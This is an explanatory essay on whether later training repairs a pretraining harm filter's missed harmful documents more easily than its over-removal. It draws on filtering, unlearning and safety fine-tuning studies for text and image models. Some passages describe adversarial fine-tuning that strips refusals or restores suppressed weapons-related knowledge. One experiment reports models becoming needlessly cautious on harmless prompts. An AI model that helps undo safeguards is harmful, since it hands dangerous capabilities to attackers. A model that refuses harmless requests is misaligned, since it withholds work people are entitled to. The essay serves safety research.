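# Whether Post-Training Repairs Missed Harmful Documents More Easily Than Over-Removal by Pretraining Filters

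## What a harm filter gets wrong and what later training can change

A large language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it gets most of its abilities from its training text. Much of that text comes from the open web, which includes abuse, instructions for crimes and technical material on weapons. Many developers therefore run a harm filter on the text before training. The filter is a classifier or word list that scores each document so that the developer can remove those that score as harmful. Rathi and Radford (2026) say in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most frontier laboratories do at least some basic filtering for safety.

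Filters leave in some harmful documents and remove some useful ones. Training continues after the model has learned from the filtered text, so the developer has later chances to correct the result. Researchers disagree about which error is easier to correct. The answer matters because a developer who can fix one kind of error later can accept more of it when filtering.

### The stages of training

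Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of web pages, books, papers and code. At each point, training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make its predictions a little better.

Midtraining comes next. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the developer mixes in more specialized or higher-quality material, such as mathematics, code and question-and-answer text. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training that keeps some general text in the mix. Midtraining produces the base model, which continues documents fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant.

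Post-training shapes the model's behavior. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and in reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and gets a reward for the good ones. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests during post-training.

Few developers publish the size of each training stage. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) collects the figures for two models whose developers do, the 7-billion-parameter version of the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 and the smaller SmolLM3.

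| Stage | Typical material | Olmo 3 7B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic papers, code | 5.93 trillion tokens | 8 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining, including training on long documents | Selected text, mathematics, code, questions and answers | 150 billion tokens | 3.2 trillion tokens |
| Post-training | Example answers, ranked answers, problems with checkable solutions | 45 billion tokens | 37.5 billion tokens |

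In both cases post-training used less than 1% as many tokens as pretraining, but it took a larger share of the time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days for the base training of a 32-billion-parameter model and about 9 for its post-training. Post-training took that long because the team ran its stages several times to find good settings and used a lot of computation to test the results. Token counts therefore understate the time and computation a post-training fix requires.

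Outside the usual training sequence, a developer can also use continued pretraining, which trains a finished base model further on ordinary documents, typically from one field. Liu and colleagues treat it as the extreme case of midtraining, in which the share of general text drops to zero, and warn that a full switch can erode general abilities. In practice, people also use the name for training on mixed data. The amount of data varies widely. *Learning Faster with Better Tokens* (2026) describes runs of 100 million tokens each for medicine and law, while *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a run of 1.27 trillion tokens, more than twelve thousand times as many, to build up Indian languages alongside English.

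Researchers disagree about how much of a model's ability comes from each stage of training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues examine the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that later training mostly selects a format for its answers. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps rising through a great deal of further training, which would be odd if the model had already learned everything it needed. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how much added information a model needs before it does a task well. A model that had only been pretrained could need megabytes or gigabytes to reach the best performance, while a post-trained model needed several orders of magnitude less to reach the same level. This is consistent with pretraining supplying the ability and post-training making it easy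 to access. But the tasks were ones like grade-school mathematics and translation, which any large web corpus teaches many times over, so we can learn little from the results about facts the corpus never contained.

### How a harm filter works

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The researchers wanted a model that knew less about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and was otherwise no worse.

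The team needed a classifier cheap enough to run over an entire pretraining corpus. They tried six methods, ranging from a text search for a list of sensitive names to a prompt that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large commercial model, a written definition of harmful content. They had no labeled documents to test these on, so a language model wrote some. Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged; 1 is perfect.) Running Sonnet over the full corpus would have cost too much, so the team used a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labeled examples, which had scored 0.94.

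This classifier gave every document a harmfulness score, and the team removed the documents that scored above a threshold. They then pretrained one model from scratch on the remaining documents and an otherwise identical model on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered set from a larger initial pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples.

The test of harmful knowledge was a set of multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark called WMDP, on which random guessing gets 25%. With the threshold at 0.939, the unfiltered model got 33.7% right and the filtered one 30.8%. A drop of 2.9 points sounds like very little, but the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above guessing to begin with. Chen and colleagues therefore score a filter by how much of the above-chance performance survives:

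$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy with filtering} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy without filtering} - \text{chance}} = \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

A score of 1 means filtering changed nothing, and a score of 0 means it reduced the model to guessing. The filter removed 2.9 of 8.7 points, or 33%. Each accuracy has a margin of ±0.4 points, so if the two were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the loss could be anywhere from about 25% to 41%.

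At this threshold, the team found no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or natural science. When they filtered too aggressively, chemistry and biology suffered most, as expected, because they are the subjects closest to the filter's target.

Two thirds of the above-chance performance survived, but not all of that came from documents the filter missed. Rathi and Radford point out that some text contributes to a capability without containing the knowledge a classifier looks for. A model trained on a lot of ordinary chemistry can work out some answers about dangerous chemistry. Even an error-free filter would presumably have left some of that performance intact, which affects what should count as a full repair.

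### Misses and over-removal

A miss, or false negative, is a harmful document that the filter leaves in. For example, a gardening forum thread might be about compost except for one post, forty posts down, in which a member uses slang to describe a working method for extracting a poison from a common plant. If the classifier scores the thread at 0.31, well under the threshold, the model trains on it.

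Over-removal occurs when a filter removes harmless or useful documents (false positives). For example, a hospital's guide for emergency staff on treating nerve-agent poisoning might name the agents, list the symptoms at each level of exposure and give the schedule of antidotes. If the classifier gives the guide a harm score of 0.96 and the filter removes it, the corpus loses the antidote information along with the rest.

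Lowering the threshold would catch more threads like the first and lose more guides like the second, and raising it would do the reverse.

Both invented examples have real counterparts. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes an article on suicide prevention that a moderation tool flags because it contains the word "self-harm". The paper also introduces a classifier for harmful web pages, and most of the classifier's false positives were pages that only reported a hateful or violent incident. The classifier had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81, so 12 of every 100 pages it flagged as toxic were not toxic, and it missed 19 of every 100 toxic pages. The test set came from a sample in which the researchers had reduced the share of safe pages, so the share of wrong flags would probably be higher on raw web text.

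A filter can also make far more of one kind of error than the other. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud, et al., 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the harmful documents, but its precision was only 44%, meaning more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Using it meant removing over 8% of the training data.

The number of errors a filter makes does not determine how much harm they do. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the content to filter out, and left a controlled share of the Spanish stories in the training data. Even a few of them restored much of the model's ability in Spanish. A language may be unusually easy to learn from a few examples, since every sentence exercises the same grammar, and a rare fact might need more repetition. Still, a filter that catches nearly all the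 targeted documents may prevent much less than nearly all of the learning.

Damage from over-removal can be hard to detect. The Anthropic team's benchmarks would show a general decline in biology, but they would be unlikely to show that a model had lost the dosing schedule for one antidote, particularly as other documents had replaced the ones removed.

Sonnet was the best classifier on Chen and colleagues' test documents, but when they added it as a second check on the small classifier's flags, the resulting filter slightly raised the model's score on the weapons questions instead of lowering it. They guess that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents. A developer may therefore not know how many errors of either kind a filter is making until the model is trained.

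### What "easier to repair" means

A repair is later training that moves a model towards the one an error-free filter would have produced. After a repair, the model will not give out the extraction method from the gardening thread, or it knows the antidotes from the hospital guide. Whether one repair is easier than the other depends on three things that people often conflate: how close it brings the model to that result, what resources it takes and how long it lasts.

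Nobody has an error-free filter to compare against, so experimenters use stand-ins. To study how far later training can restore what a filter removed, they usually remove a whole subject, train the model on it again, and compare it with an otherwise identical model that never lost the subject. The result can depend on the measure. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medical text from pretraining and, for some models, also trained against medical documents during it. With enough later training on medical papers, the models trained against medical documents predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Even after more of that training, they still did worse on medical questions than models that had only been filtered.

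Repairs can be compared by how much data and computation they take. A repair that takes more than pretraining again with a better filter is pointless. A common measure is the number of fine-tuning tokens needed to reach some target. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, a filtered model of about 1 billion parameters matched its unfiltered counterpart on medical papers after 0.10 million tokens. Shilov and colleagues filtered biology out of a model trained on Wikipedia, and it needed 85 to 92 million tokens to catch up on biology. The models, subjects and filters all differed, so these figures are only meaningful when compared with others from the same experiment. When Shilov and colleagues instead used unlearning, which is training applied after pretraining to make a model lose particular knowledge, 13 million tokens undid it.

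Durability is how much further training a repair or a filter's effect can withstand. That training may be benign fine-tuning, in which a customer adapts the model to a harmless purpose and accidentally weakens a safeguard, or adversarial fine-tuning, in which someone tries to restore a suppressed capability. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found that the effect of filtering out text related to biological threats withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards they compared it with.

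These experiments are easy to misread because one measurement can answer two of the questions. If a filtered model relearns a subject from very little text, the filter's effect was not durable, which is a problem when the subject is dangerous, but it also means that little text is needed to repair the mistake when the filter has removed a useful subject. Most of the experiments come from researchers worried about attackers, so their results have to be reinterpreted for a developer who wants the knowledge back.

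The disputed claim is that a developer can repair a harm filter's misses more easily than its over-removal. It has two halves, and both must be true. The suppression half holds that post-training can reliably stop a model from using facts or showing behaviors it learned from the missed documents. The restoration half holds that later training cannot restore what the model would have learned from the wrongly removed documents, or can do so only at great expense. How hard restoration is depends on what "later training" includes. Teaching a model a lost field of medicine through post-training alone, with its few tens of billions of tokens of mostly questions and answers, is much harder than teaching it through continued pretraining, where the developer can feed in the missing documents.

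## The view that misses are easier to repair

In 2021 Jeff Wu, who worked on fine-tuning at OpenAI, wrote a short essay, *Filtering vs finetuning*, about how to keep a language model from writing racist text. A developer can remove racist documents before pretraining and hope the model never learns to write like them. Or the developer can keep them, use pretraining to teach the model knowledge, and teach it behavior in a second stage. In that second stage, the developer would train the model to argue against a racist thesis when a user asks for an essay defending it.

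Wu thought filtering was easier than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes good data, probably produced with human help, and it forces the developer to decide what the model should do in difficult cases. A developer who filters can avoid many of those decisions by removing anything doubtful. Wu also counted this against filtering, because the developer still hasn't worked out what behavior they want. In an analogy Wu admitted was very imperfect, parents raising an anti-racist child do better to teach the child about racism and how to combat it than to shelter the child from it.

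Filtering may also fail to stop a model from writing the racist essay if the model has read plenty of other essays and some statements close to the racist thesis. Wu expected this problem to get worse as models got better at generalizing, and expected fine-tuning to get easier because better models would need fewer examples. Wu concluded that fine-tuning "seems better to me in principle", but had no strong opinion on what developers should do right away and thought pretraining data clearly needed improvement.

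The essay compares filtering with fine-tuning, but its argument extends easily to misses and over-removal. If even a perfectly filtered model can write racist essays, the developer has to train the model not to write them anyway, and a few missed documents add little to that work, whereas over-removal creates work the developer would not otherwise have had.

### Meta's decision not to filter Llama 2

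Meta used similar reasoning for Llama 2, a family of models that it released for download in 2023. The team left out some websites that held a lot of personal information but did no further filtering. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, give three reasons:

- The model would be useful for more tasks, such as detecting hate speech.
- Meta would avoid the "accidental demographic erasure sometimes caused by over-scrubbing", in which a filter deletes harmless text about some groups along with the abuse.
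- The chat version could "generalize more effectively during safety tuning with fewer examples".

If the claim about fewer examples is right, missed documents help with the repair. Touvron and colleagues cite three earlier papers to support the claim and say they observed the same thing, but they give no figures and had no filtered Llama 2 for comparison. Later experiments that add toxic text to pretraining test the claim more directly.

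Little of the corpus was toxic. In a sample of the English documents, a classifier gave about 0.2% a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. If those documents were of average length, that would still come to roughly 4 billion of the 2 trillion training tokens. The classifier probably missed some toxic documents because it averaged the scores of individual lines, so one harmful post in a long gardening thread would hardly change the thread's score.

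The largest Llama 2 base model wrote toxic text 24.6% of the time on ToxiGen, a test of how often models write such text about different groups, compared with 21.8% for the largest Llama 1 model. Touvron and colleagues speculate that the lack of aggressive filtering may be why Llama 2 did no better than other models. They warn developers to deploy the base models only after significant safety tuning. Meta released the base models as well as the chat versions, so anyone who built on a base model had to do that tuning themselves.

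Meta began its own repair with a few thousand demonstrations. After these, the model often wrote safe answers in more detail than the average annotator did, and the team switched to reinforcement learning from human preferences. In a later experiment, the team combined about 900,000 samples of helpfulness data with up to 100,000 samples of safety data. As they added safety data, performance on risky prompts improved and average helpfulness stayed level. So a few thousand examples taught the model the general habit of answering safely, but many more still improved it, particularly its worst answers.

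Other developers seem to have moved in the same direction. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that interest in filtering pretraining data had dropped sharply in favor of post-training measures. Some of the apparent drop may just be secrecy, since many of the newer reports hardly describe their data.

### What the filters delete

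Stranisci and Hardmeier also measured the kind of erasure that worried Meta. They took five samples of about 100,000 English web pages each and found the sentences that mention a known person. They ran common harm filters over those sentences and counted how many mentions each filter removed. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonized countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

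| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of mostly sexual words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| List of hate-speech terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| FastText hate-speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |

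Most of the filters removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men, although the difference was tiny for Perspective. Not every deletion is a mistake, since the occupation the filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor, and a developer may want some of those pages gone. Other deletions are probably errors, since one of the sexual word list's most frequent matches was "dick", which is also a man's name.

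The losses are small next to those from quality filters, which developers use to remove badly written pages. The two quality filters in the benchmark removed between 11% and 45% of mentions, and they removed more mentions of men than of women. If a developer already uses a quality filter, the harm filter may not be the main reason people are missing from the data. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained no models, so it is also unclear how much removing 4% of the mentions would reduce a model's recall of facts about anyone.

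### The argument in steps

The case for tolerating misses rests on three premises:

1. Later training can change a model's behavior with few examples.
2. A model needs many exposures to learn a fact.
3. If a filter has removed the text that teaches something, post-training has nothing to draw out.

If all three are true, a developer should let more harmful documents through in order to lose fewer useful ones.

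This view is plausible because habits may be easier to teach than facts. Refusing to help with poisons is one habit that covers thousands of questions, so a few examples might teach it. An antidote schedule is a set of arbitrary numbers, so knowing one dose doesn't help with the next. Post-training can make a model more willing to state a dose it learned earlier, but it can't make the model recall a dose it never saw.

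Neither Wu nor Touvron and colleagues give evidence that facts need many exposures. Relearning experiments such as Glarou and Jaggi's with medicine can test this. If a model does have to see a fact many times, one missed forum post may not teach it the extraction method, which leaves little to repair, and losing one hospital guide may not matter much either, as long as other documents give the same schedule. The damage is greater when the filter removes those documents too, which is likely, because a classifier tends to give similar documents similar scores.

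Wu's forecast conflicts with the premise that removed text leaves nothing to draw out, because a filtered model that can still work out how to write a racist essay must have something left. The premise is more convincing for arbitrary facts than for attitudes or styles of writing. Shilov and colleagues tested it in a biology experiment, where their unlearned model needed far less text to recover than their filtered one. This suggests that unlearning left some knowledge to draw out and filtering left less. The premise also applies only to what a model knows unaided, since a developer can still supply the missing hospital guide through a search tool.

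### Early evidence that a few examples are enough

The early experiments mostly tested the premise that a few examples are enough to change a model's behavior. A month after Wu's essay, Solaiman and Dennison's *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021) described fine-tuning GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, on just 80 questions with answers of at most 340 words each. Seventy questions covered broad topics such as history and technology. The other ten targeted subjects the model had handled badly, such as what makes a person beautiful.

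Human raters, who did not know which model had written which answer, found that the fine-tuned models matched the intended values better. Automatic toxicity scores also fell, and by more than they did after fine-tuning on ordinary excerpts from books and Wikipedia. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, improved the most, consistent with Wu's forecast, and its scores on most capability tests stayed within 1% of the original's. However, some smaller fine-tuned models still associated Muslims with terrorism, and in other cases new biases replaced the old ones.

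Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, tested more dangerous requests. They fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's first generation of these models, on 20,000 general instructions. They read its answers to 50 malicious requests and found 44 unsafe. They then trained versions with 100 to 2,000 added safety examples, most of them refusals. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100, and 500 to 1,000, about 2% to 5% of the training examples, were enough to reduce it substantially. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

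Both experiments started from base models trained on large amounts of web text, as would a developer whose filter had missed harmful documents. But Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests and expected skilled attackers to get around the training. A model that refuses to describe the extraction method from the gardening thread may still retain the information.

Too many safety examples make the model overly cautious. With 2,000 of them, it was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless test prompts, including questions such as where to shoot a photo. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports a similar effect from adding too many safety examples during later fine-tuning. A doctor who asks about nerve-agent antidotes gets no more help from a model that refuses than from one that never read the hospital guide. But the developer of the model that refuses is better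 off, because the knowledge is still in the model and a better mix of examples may make it available again.

### Whether models forget unsafe examples first

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, found a possible reason why so little safety training is needed. They first trained models on safe examples. They then fine-tuned them on a mixture of unsafe examples, safe examples and ordinary tasks, as might happen when a company adapts a model using its own messy data. Finally, they trained the models on safe examples again and measured how much of the mixture the models forgot:

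$$r(t,x,y) = s\big(f(x,\theta_{t_0}),\,y\big) - s\big(f(x,\theta_t),\,y\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the answer the model had trained on, and $f(x,\theta)$ is the model's answer with parameters $\theta$. The parameters are $\theta_{t_0}$ just before the final safety training and $\theta_t$ at step $t$ of it. The function $s$ measures how many words the model's answer shares with $y$, so a larger $r$ means more forgetting.

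The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model forgot the unsafe examples more than it forgot the safe examples or the tasks. In the test on stereotypes, the final safety training cut its bias score from 0.57 to 0.01, where 0 means no lean towards stereotypes. Training on the mixture had raised the model's score on a question-answering task from 45.7 to 82.4, and the safety training lowered it to 75.7, a loss of less than a fifth of that gain.

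The smallest model, with 334 million parameters, did not forget selectively. Larger models did, but only when the safe examples dealt with the same kind of harm as the unsafe ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that safe examples directly contradict unsafe ones of the same kind but have little to do with ordinary tasks. A developer would then need safe examples for each kind of harm the filter missed, and might not know which kinds those are.

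The bigger problem is that the models learned the unsafe examples in a short round of fine-tuning, after they had already learned to behave safely. Zhao and colleagues describe the recovery as the model recalling its earlier safe training. A model that learned abuse during pretraining may have no such training to recall. Its pretraining data may also have contained abuse in many forms, mixed in with ordinary language, which could make the behavior harder to remove. So the experiment is good evidence about undoing bad fine-tuning, but much weaker evidence about repairing a filter's misses.

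Newer results have the same weakness. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred harmless examples could repair a model that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly malicious. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) needed only one example, but it used models that already had safety training. One of these, Mistral 7B, complied with 23.6% of harmful requests at first, 98.5% after harmful fine-tuning and 16.4% after the repair. That is fairly near its starting rate, as one would expect if the example mostly brought back the earlier training.

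In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced the internal features behind this malicious behavior to web documents about villains and domination in pretraining text. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misbehave, but fine-tuning on artificial instructions and responses based on the same content did. This gives the view some support, since a missed story about a villain may do little harm by itself, although they too tested the documents in fine-tuning.

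A more direct test is to include harmful text in pretraining and check which of its effects remain after post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) did this with text about misbehaving AI systems and found that post-training weakened the effects but did not remove them.

Zhao and colleagues themselves favored filtering, at least for fine-tuning data. When they alternated rounds of unsafe and safe training, the bias came back as soon as the model was trained on the unsafe data again, and it got worse over several rounds. Filtering the unsafe examples out of the mixture beforehand left slightly more bias (0.08) than safety training did, but the model scored 83.1 on the question-answering task, compared with 75.7 after safety training.

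## The view that over-removal is easier to repair

The opposite view is that a developer should set the filter to remove too much and later add back whatever turns out to be missing. OpenAI stated this view most clearly in a 2022 post about DALL-E 2, an image generator trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. The company used classifiers to find violent and sexual images, and it chose thresholds that favored catching all the bad images over keeping all the good ones. It reasoned that "we can always fine-tune our model with more data later", whereas making a model forget something is much harder.

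Wu and the Llama 2 team expected roughly the opposite of what OpenAI claimed. OpenAI's post describes no attempt to make a model forget anything, so its claim about forgetting was a judgment. The post does have evidence about over-removal, because the filter removed too much and the company had to deal with the result.

### What the DALL-E 2 filter removed

OpenAI's team started each classifier with a few hundred examples of images to remove and images to keep, then looked for its mistakes. To reduce false positives, they set the threshold low enough to catch nearly every harmful image and had people label what the classifier flagged. To reduce misses, they trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labeled data to find the harmful images it tended to miss, then had people label the images that looked most similar to those.

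The final filters still removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images broke no rule. So OpenAI lost several million harmless images, at least 2.5% of the data, that it would have liked to keep.

OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and graphic content, but when asked for "a ceo", it drew almost only men. The unfiltered copy also favored men, though less strongly. The likely cause was that filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in more sexualized contexts and that the classifiers might also be biased. Stranisci and Hardmeier found a similar pattern in text filters.

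### Correcting the balance

OpenAI gave more weight in training to the kinds of image that the filter had removed disproportionately. In the post's example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and the filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Counting every dog picture twice in training restores the even balance.

To do this without listing subjects by hand, the team trained another classifier to guess whether an image $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. They showed it equal numbers from each, and set the weight of each image to

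$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)} = \frac{p_{\text{unfiltered}}(x)}{p_{\text{filtered}}(x)}$$

The second step follows from Bayes' rule. An image's weight is the share of the unfiltered dataset made up of that kind of image, divided by its share of the filtered dataset. If the classifier is 80% sure that an image came from the unfiltered data, the image gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. In the example, dogs get (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5 and cats get (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.75, so each dog image counts twice as much as each cat image.

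The team kept this classifier simple so that it would learn broad categories but give uncertain predictions for individual images. A classifier that had learned exactly which images the filter rejects would give every surviving image the same weight, so the weighting would have no effect.

When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that had shown the bias. In the reweighted captions, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original values.

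So the team repaired a side effect of over-removal after training, without new data. But the method can only give more weight to the data that is left, so it can't help if a filter has removed every picture of some subject. Removing the hospital guide on nerve agents would cause a loss of that kind, since giving the remaining medical pages more weight would not teach the model the antidote doses.

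### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI went further and put removed images back. In late 2022 it released version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download. The training data came from LAION-5B, a public index of more than 5 billion images and captions, and a detector estimated how likely each image was to be unsafe. The developers set the threshold at 0.1, so the filter rejected even images that the detector scored as probably safe.

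Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, defended the strict filter on the same grounds as OpenAI. In The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, he argues that it is difficult to remove content from a model after training and much easier to add it, and that users who wanted sexual images could fine-tune the model on them.

Users complained that the model was worse at drawing people. Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Within weeks, the developers raised the threshold to 0.98, so that the filter rejected only images the detector was almost certain were unsafe, and trained the model further. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* lists the training steps for the two main models, which differ in image size.

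| Model | Steps at threshold 0.1 | Further steps at threshold 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 512 pixels | 1,400,000 | None |
| 2.1, 512 pixels | 1,400,000 (from 2.0) | 220,000 |
| 2.0, 768 pixels | 1,690,000 | None |
| 2.1, 768 pixels | 1,745,000 (1,690,000 from 2.0) | 155,000 |

For the smaller image size, the repair took about 16% as many steps as the original training. If the developers kept the batch size of 2,048 that the card gives for version 2.0, the model saw about 450 million images during the repair, counting repeats. For a language model, the equivalent would be a large run of continued pretraining.

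Stability AI reported better anatomy, better hands and a wider range of art styles, but gave no measurements. It attributed the changes to more data and more training as well as the looser filter, so it is hard to know how much the restored images contributed. The model card for 2.1 still includes a warning that the model may draw faces and people badly. This is weak evidence that the repair failed, because the card reuses text from earlier versions and still lists the old filter threshold in one place.

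Some of the abilities users missed had disappeared for reasons unrelated to the filter. Version 2.0 could no longer imitate certain artists, and many users assumed that the company had deleted those artists' work. According to Mostaque in The Decoder, the cause was a new text encoder, the component that interprets the user's prompt. Earlier versions used OpenAI's encoder, which was trained on many pictures of celebrities and artists, while LAION's replacement was not. Users who wanted those subjects and styles back would have to fine-tune the model to add them.

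The looser filter probably let some sexual content back in too. Three research teams ran the same prompts, which tend to produce inappropriate images, through Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a later version, and counted nudity with an automatic detector. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) tested version 2.0, while *Selective Amnesia* (2023) and *RealEra* (2024) report figures for version 2.1.

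| Source | What the detector counted | Version 1.4 | Later version | Later as share of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues | Images with exposed body parts | 796 | 417 (version 2.0) | 52% |
| *Selective Amnesia* | Exposed body parts | 809 | 555 (version 2.1) | 69% |
| *RealEra* | Exposed body parts | 743 | 586 (version 2.1) | 79% |

The first row counts images and the others count body parts, including armpits and feet, so the increase from 52% to 69% or 79% is only suggestive. Still, loosening the threshold could well let harmful images back in along with the harmless ones. Recovering only the harmless ones would take a better classifier.

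The same experiments also count against the claim that forgetting is harder. Gandikota and colleagues took version 1.4, which had trained on plenty of nudity, and fine-tuned it to avoid the concept in 1,000 steps, using one example at a time and no new images. In *RealEra*'s count, the resulting model produced 123 exposed body parts, far fewer than version 2.1. By this measure, suppressing a concept took a tiny fraction of the training that Stability AI used to restore people. The comparison is rough, because Stability AI was trying to improve the whole model and may have trained for much longer than it needed to. A low count also doesn't show that the model has forgotten the concept. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment on text, undoing unlearning took much less retraining than undoing filtering.

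### Why EleutherAI worries more about under-filtering

Over-removal needs little repair if it does little damage. The *Deep Ignorance* researchers, several of whom work at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, reached roughly this conclusion. In their blog post, they write that their results moved them towards thinking that "underfiltering is a more common concern than overfiltering".

The simplest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed any document that contained two or more terms from a list of 6,178 biological terms. This is the low-precision biology filter that Shilov and colleagues cite. The team knew it was crude and chose to over-filter to keep misses low. It removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. A second version used the list alone for pretraining, but during midtraining a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored about half of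 them. *Deep Ignorance* compares the models trained with each version to a model of the same size trained on the same number of unfiltered tokens.

| Test | No filter | Word list throughout | Classifier review in midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat questions, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biothreat questions, answer options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
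| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models scored about 25% on the biothreat questions, which is what random guessing gets. On the multiple-choice version, filtering removed only 42% to 50% of the above-chance score. General scores barely changed, except that MMLU fell 1.7 points with the stricter filter and LAMBADA rose 7 points with the other. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and there is no obvious reason that removing virology papers would help with that, so differences of a few points may come from incidental changes in the training mixture.

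These benchmarks are poorly suited to finding what the filter wrongly removed. The word list includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells", "microcephaly" and the name of an HIV drug. A page explaining how vaccines produce lasting immunity could easily contain two of the terms. But PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag don't test medical knowledge, and MMLU's questions are spread over dozens of subjects. The team separately tested harmless biology but left out virology and medical genetics, where over-removal should be worst, because those subjects overlap too much with the biothreat questions.

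The model's size and amount of training data also matter. It had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, about a tenth of what Olmo 3 7B saw. A model that scores 45% on MMLU may not know many rare facts with or without a filter. A stronger model would learn more of them from the full data, so it would have more to lose from filtering. *Deep Ignorance* warns that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't measure, though it says better classifiers should solve the problem.

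They also found a way to supply missing knowledge without training. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model with it. They suggest that a developer could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. This would work for the hospital guide as long as somebody knows it is missing and adds it.

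### The argument from irreversibility

The strongest reason to prefer over-removal applies to open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, or weights, for anyone to download, run and retrain. Thinking Machines, which had recently released two such models, states in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that "release is irreversible".

Suppose a filter misses the gardening thread, and a developer publishes a model that has learned the poison-extraction method from it. Post-training has taught the model to refuse requests for the method, but a user can fine-tune the refusal away. If the developer discovers the mistake and publishes a better version, anyone who wants the method can keep using the old one. If the filter instead removed the hospital guide, the developer can train the model on the guide and publish a new version, and doctors who want the antidote doses have good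 reason to switch.

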